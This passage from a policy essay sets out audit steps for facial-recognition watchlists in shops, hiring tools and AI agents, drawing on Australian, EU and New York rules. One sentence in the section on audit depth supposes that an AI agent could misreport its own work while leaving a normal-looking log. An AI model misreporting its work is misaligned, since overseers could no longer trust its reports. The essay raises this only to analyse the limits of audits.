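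The stated purpose matters most because the later steps of the audit depend on it. Bunnings won partly by defining its problem as repeat offending by known people, which few tools other than facial recognition can address. An auditor can guard against such narrow definitions by asking whether anything else could, in theory, achieve the stated purpose. "Fewer assaults on staff" passes, because guards or a different store layout might also achieve it. "Recognising banned customers at the door" fails, because it describes what the software does. The Tribunal accepted a purpose much like that one, so a retailer could fail the audit and still win its case.

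Most shops have too few incidents to measure the benefit. By the same rough calculation as for the Foodstuffs trial, a shop with 50 serious incidents a year that compared itself with one similar shop would have a standard error of about 28%, so a fall of a third could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error to 5% would take about 1,600 incidents in each group and period, far more than Foodstuffs' 25 supermarkets had. An evaluator would also have to separate the software's effect from that of other measures. Bunnings in Australia, for example, also plans to use licence plate recognition and body-worn cameras, according to Information Age.

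Auditing every site is difficult when each has few incidents. In its July 2026 guide, the OAIC lets a company cover several stores in one assessment if they are substantially similar, but expects the company to record how it chose the group and why the stores are alike. Relevant differences include each store's threats, size, entrances and products, and whether the company wants to stop violence or fraud. An auditor could therefore assess the need for scanning store by store, but pool data from similar stores to measure its effect. The company would have to show that a store with few incidents had a problem of its own, but could use the pooled results as evidence that the software worked.

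The comparison with milder measures should include a smaller version of the same system. The OAIC suggests choosing software that collects less, or using it only in particular parts of a store. Kmart could have photographed only the people who came to the returns counter and compared them with its watchlist. It would have lost the footage of people entering, but it would not have stored the face of everyone who came in.

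The guide says companies must check what proportion of the system's predictions are correct. A company could count every face the software correctly ignored as a correct prediction, so an auditor should ask for the share of alerts that staff confirmed, which was only 69% at Foodstuffs.

Auditors can't check what staff do from staff notes alone, which were incomplete at Foodstuffs and mostly missing at Rite Aid. An auditor could pick 50 alerts at random and watch the security footage of what happened next. This works only if the shop still has the footage, which is another reason to follow the OAIC's suggestion of keeping footage and a record of the match instead of the biometric template.

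Auditors should treat suppliers with the same scepticism. The OAIC recommends contracts with review and audit clauses, a detailed record of what the system collects and holds, and written confirmation when the contract ends that the supplier has deleted everything. Someone also has to inspect the supplier's server. Paperwork alone would probably not have uncovered the five million templates held by Cadillac Fairview's supplier, because nobody at the supplier knew why they existed.

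Repeating the audit on a fixed date isn't enough either. 7-Eleven's cameras started taking pictures again because its supplier had replaced the tablets, and a yearly check might have missed that for months. In *Australia Privacy Update*, the law firm White & Case advises companies to update their assessment whenever the system or their data handling changes. Following that advice would have prompted a check when the new tablets arrived.

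### The regulator's guide and its checklist

The OAIC's guide covers all of these steps to some degree, and it covers suppliers and multiple sites in more detail than the rulings do. It also tells companies to periodically audit whether facial recognition is still effective and necessary. It strongly recommends that they publish their privacy impact assessment, or at least a summary if security or commercial reasons prevent that. Publication lets outsiders compare the plan with the results. Because Bunnings published its New Zealand assessment, readers could see that the assessment relied on a supermarket's trial.

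But the guide contains few fixed requirements. Much of it is questions that companies "should consider", such as how they can quantify the benefits, and it gives no error rate or level of benefit at which a company should stop. This is partly because the Privacy Act applies to every kind of business, and a figure that suits a supermarket might not suit a casino.

The shorter companion document, the OAIC's *Privacy essentials checklist for considering facial recognition in physical settings*, has eight tick-box questions. They cover the risk assessment, the legal basis, the privacy policy, notice, accuracy and bias, security, deletion and governance. Half of them concern what the company tells people and how it protects or deletes their data. Whether the system works comes up only under "suitability", part of the legal basis, and no question covers what employees do after an alert. A shop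 could honestly tick all eight boxes without knowing how many of its alerts were wrong, because the accuracy question is only whether it has "taken steps".

The checklist would still have helped Bunnings in 2018. According to the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, the company accepted before the Tribunal that it had not even written a threshold assessment, the short check of whether a full privacy impact assessment is needed. The checklist works well for identifying companies that haven't thought about privacy, but much less well for identifying those that have but still run a bad system.

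### The duty to disclose automated decisions

All the steps assume that somebody knows the system exists. From 10 December 2026, Australian companies will have to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, which could help regulators and campaigners find systems sooner. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), a consultation paper from May, sets out three conditions, all of which must apply:

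- The company has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

The policy must then list the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds it substantially helps a person make. Almost any software can count. The paper's example is a spreadsheet that scores calls to a domestic violence hotline, where the score is a key factor in deciding which caller staff attend to first. A spreadsheet that only works out a caller's age from her date of birth would not count, because it contributes too little to the decision.

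The OAIC announced its final guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that a company can't avoid the duty just by having an employee make the final decision. Relevant factors include how much the employee relies on the program and whether they can overrule it. A watchlist alert that leads a guard to remove a shopper would therefore probably meet the first condition. Whether removal affects her significantly is less clear. It might if the shop is the only supermarket in town, but probably not if it sells garden furniture and there is a similar shop across the road.

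The duty gives people information, but the OAIC acknowledges in its paper that they gain no right to contest a decision or ask for more information, and that the person affected need not be notified. Western Australia's privacy law has gone further since 1 July 2026. The organisations it covers must tell people about significant automated decisions, explain on request how the system is used, and let them ask for a human to intervene.

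Disclosure duties also work badly when companies or agencies don't follow them. In October 2025 the OAIC looked at 23 Australian government agencies that had legal authority to use automated decisions and already had to publish information about how they operate. Only four (17%) disclosed automated decisions in that information. Another two seemed to be using automation without disclosing it there. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the other 17 used it, and some may not have.

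A regulator can easily penalise a missing line in a privacy policy because it can check the policy without entering the company. Neely (2026), in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*, reports that the OAIC reviewed the policies of around 60 organisations this year, including pharmacies and car rental firms, and found that a significant proportion did not comply. Penalties for a policy that lacks required content can reach A$66,000, and the regulator doesn't have to show that anyone suffered harm. On 3 December the OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices under its new powers. Notices are much faster than a determination and suit visible omissions, but they can't easily settle whether scanning was necessary.

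### What the EU's AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the system itself as well as the data. It classes remote biometric identification, which would include a shop's watchlist system, as high-risk. That classification does not make such systems lawful, and Mercadona would still have lost under the GDPR. The Act's ban on live facial recognition in public places applies only to law enforcement.

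The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The duties therefore have no enforcement record yet to compare with the rulings.

Several of the duties correspond to weaknesses that regulators found in shops. At least two competent, trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is close to the rule Foodstuffs adopted. The system must be able to log which database it searched, the image that led to a match, and who checked the match. The company using it must generally keep the logs for at least six months. An auditor in Europe would therefore have more to work with than one at Foodstuffs, which deletes the faces of matched people by midnight if staff take no action. But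 the list of things to log doesn't include whether the match was correct, a record that would have exposed Rite Aid's bad pictures.

The Act also puts duties on suppliers, whom the rulings mostly did not address. A supplier must test its system's accuracy and state it in the instructions. If the system is biometric and the supplier hasn't fully followed the official standards, an independent body must assess it. These duties would make it harder for a retailer to sign a contract like Rite Aid's, in which nobody vouched for the software.

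The Act requires less evidence about whether the system is worth using. Its assessment of effects on fundamental rights applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Ordinary shops don't have to do one, although the GDPR still requires a data protection assessment. So a European supermarket could meet all its duties under the Act without showing that facial recognition had prevented any assaults.

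### Trying the audit on software that ranks job applicants

The AI Act also classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, and a CV-screening tool is a good test of whether the steps work outside shops. Suppose a company receives 2,000 applications for warehouse jobs, software ranks them, and recruiters read only the top 200.

A company can easily state the purpose too vaguely to test. Software meant to "process applications efficiently" can hardly fail, but if the purpose is to hire people who do the job well and stay, an auditor can check whether the software achieves it. The harm is also different. Nobody accuses the applicants of anything, but someone whom the software wrongly ranks low loses a chance of a job and probably never finds out why.

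Showing the benefit is harder for the company than for a shop, because the company never learns how the people it rejected would have done. A shop can count assaults whether or not its software raised an alert. The company could instead draw 50 CVs at random from the 1,800 the software ranked lowest and mix them with the others, without telling the recruiters which were which. If recruiters would have shortlisted 10 of the 50, that suggests the software rejected about 360 suitable people, more than the total number it put forward. The recruiters may be wrong about who would do the job well, but their judgments are a fair check on whether the software can stand in for them.

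The step on milder measures means something different for software that screens CVs. A recruiter who reads a CV sees as much personal information as the software does, so privacy gives little reason to prefer the recruiter. It is better to compare the software with other ways of narrowing the pool of applicants, such as a short skills test or a few clear minimum requirements.

The errors are easier to measure by group if applicants give their sex and ethnicity. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software passed 144 of 1,200 men and 56 of 800 women,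 the rates would be 12% and 7%, and the ratio for women about 0.58. American regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city sets no minimum ratio.

An impact ratio compares outcomes between groups but doesn't measure whether the decisions are right. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1. The ratio also covers only people who applied. The OAIC's paper describes a fictional job site that shows an engineering advert mainly to men because most of the firm's engineers are men. An audit of the applications would miss a woman who never saw the advert, and the paper raises the question of whether she has been the subject of a "decision".

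The best recent evidence for the step on staff is an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim, Anna-Maria Gueorguieva and colleagues. 528 people chose between job candidates, with or without simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The result fits what happened at Rite Aid and in Rotorua, and it means that leaving the final decision to a recruiter does not guarantee that a biased ranking will be corrected.

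Giving notice to job applicants is easier than giving it at a shop door because applicants deal with the company in writing. HopgoodGanim Lawyers think Australia's new duty may require an employer to explain that software uses applicants' qualifications, employment history and interview responses to shortlist them. The employer can't leave this to its supplier. According to the OAIC's paper, a company that buys another firm's system to rank applicants has "arranged for" it, just as 7-Eleven was responsible for the pictures its supplier collected.

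New York's experience with regulating hiring tools suggests that companies will disclose little if they decide for themselves whether the rules apply. Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can decide that its recruiters do none of these and publish nothing.

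The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants can hardly complain about tools they don't know exist.

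Australia's duty covers more tools, since a program only has to be a key factor in a person's decision. But it relies on the same self-assessment and requires no audit. A stronger system would combine Australia's broad test for which tools count, New York's independent measurement, and a regulator that investigates without waiting for complaints.

### An agent with no single purpose

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system, so it can carry out tasks in several steps. A company might give one to all its employees. On Monday it might summarise customer complaints, on Tuesday decide which of those customers get refunds, and on Wednesday draft a performance review for a manager.

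The audit runs into trouble at the start because the agent's purpose, "helping staff with their work", is too broad to limit what it collects. It would justify reading almost any file in the company. Kmart's description of its purpose was circular rather than too broad, but it also made the collection always look necessary. The company using the agent also can't measure the benefit of "helping" or say which less intrusive measure would have been enough.

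One answer is to audit the agent's decisions rather than the agent itself. The OAIC's paper suggests this approach when it says that an employer has arranged for an automated decision if it permits employees to use an AI chat tool to draft assessments that determine promotions, even if the employer didn't buy the tool. HopgoodGanim Lawyers add that using AI to draft an email or summarise a document generally won't trigger the duty unless the output substantially informs a significant decision about someone. A company could therefore go through its agent's logs, pick out the tasks that affect people's money, jobs or access to services, and put each frequent one through the steps. Refunds would work well because there are many of them, staff can recheck a sample, and the company can compare the agent with the old process.

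This leaves out one-off tasks. A manager might ask the agent once to work out which of 30 employees to make redundant. That request may matter more to the people concerned than ten thousand refunds, but there is no earlier rate of harm, no comparison group and no second round in which to improve.

For such cases the company could apply the necessity test to the agent's permissions, which are fixed even when its tasks aren't. It would have to say why the agent needs each source of data and each power to act. An agent that handles refunds needs order records but not employees' sick notes, and it may need to pay out A$50 without approval but not A$5,000. Limiting permissions in this way resembles the OAIC's suggestion that a shop scan faces only in some parts of the store. It reduces the damage from tasks nobody foresaw, though it doesn't show that any particular task went well.

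The audit step that checks what staff did changes most for AI agents. In shops, a person stands between the alert and the customer. An agent can send the refusal itself, so there may be no staff action to check unless the company requires someone to approve decisions with serious effects. But an agent can also log everything it reads, writes and pays, which would give auditors a more complete record than Rite Aid or Kmart had.

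Companies that buy agents will often start with little information from suppliers. Leon Staufer, Kevin Feng, Kevin Wei and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) and found no public information on third-party testing for 23 of them. Suppliers also change the underlying model, sometimes every few months, so a company that audits its agent once a year may be relying on results for a version it no longer uses. It would need a fixed set of test tasks to rerun after each change.

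### Arguments over how far the template reaches

The template's main strength is that auditors can use it without access to the model. The FTC did not need to examine the code of Rite Aid's software to show that one picture had set off alerts on both coasts. An auditor who studied only the model would also have missed the company's choices, which caused much of the harm.

Researchers who study AI audits have good reasons to want deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a system and see its answers will miss problems that its inner workings or development records would reveal. In a related argument, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify leading AI developers' safety claims through deep, secure access to non-public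 information.

These proposals mostly address a different question, which is what a powerful model might do in circumstances nobody has yet seen. A shop's mistakes tend to come to light because a misidentified customer can show identification. A wrongly rejected job applicant has no such easy proof, and an agent that misreports its own work might leave a log that looks normal. An audit of real use finds less when mistakes are harder to see, so the template suits watchlists best, hiring tools less well and agents least.

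The most practical objection is that most of the rulings took five years or more. A supplier might replace an agent's model many times in that period, leaving a ruling about a product that no longer exists. But a company can run the audit itself before anyone investigates, and regulators ruled much faster where they knew about the system from the start. The delay is therefore more a reason not to wait for complaints than a reason to reject the audit steps.

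The audit also depends on records that the company makes and keeps. A company could define incidents generously, log false alerts as "unclear", or write nothing down. The FTC partly addressed this by treating the absence of records as a failing in itself. Inspecting servers, watching footage or sending in test customers also helps, because these checks don't rely on the company's notes, though none of them is cheap.

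The law may require less than the audit does. Because Australian law requires only a reasonable belief, a retailer whose system had no measurable effect in its first year might still have been entitled to start using it. Continuing to use it would be harder to justify, because a reasonable person would take the results into account. This gives the repeat audit some legal force, but it also gives a cynical company a reason not to measure the system's effect.

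Privacy law also tends to protect data better than it protects people from what companies do with it. Deleting the data quickly does little for a man whom two employees wrongly remove from a shop, and it may leave him without evidence. An audit of hiring tools or AI agents would need to draw less on the rulings about consent than on discrimination law and consumer law, which the FTC used against Rite Aid.

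People who follow the same steps can reach opposite results, as Australia's Commissioner and Tribunal did over Bunnings. An audit would have narrowed that disagreement, for instance by giving them an error rate and an estimate of the assaults prevented. But an auditor has no special authority to decide how many scans one prevented assault justifies, because that is a value judgement.

Regulators could still make the judgement harder to fudge by requiring companies to set their own limits before launch. A retailer would write down the results that would make it switch the system off, such as more than half of its alerts being wrong, or no detectable fall in assaults across its stores after a year. Rite Aid's order contained a small rule of this kind, which required the company to remove any picture linked to two wrong alerts. A company's limits might be too lenient, but the regulator and the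 public could read them and object before the system was switched on.
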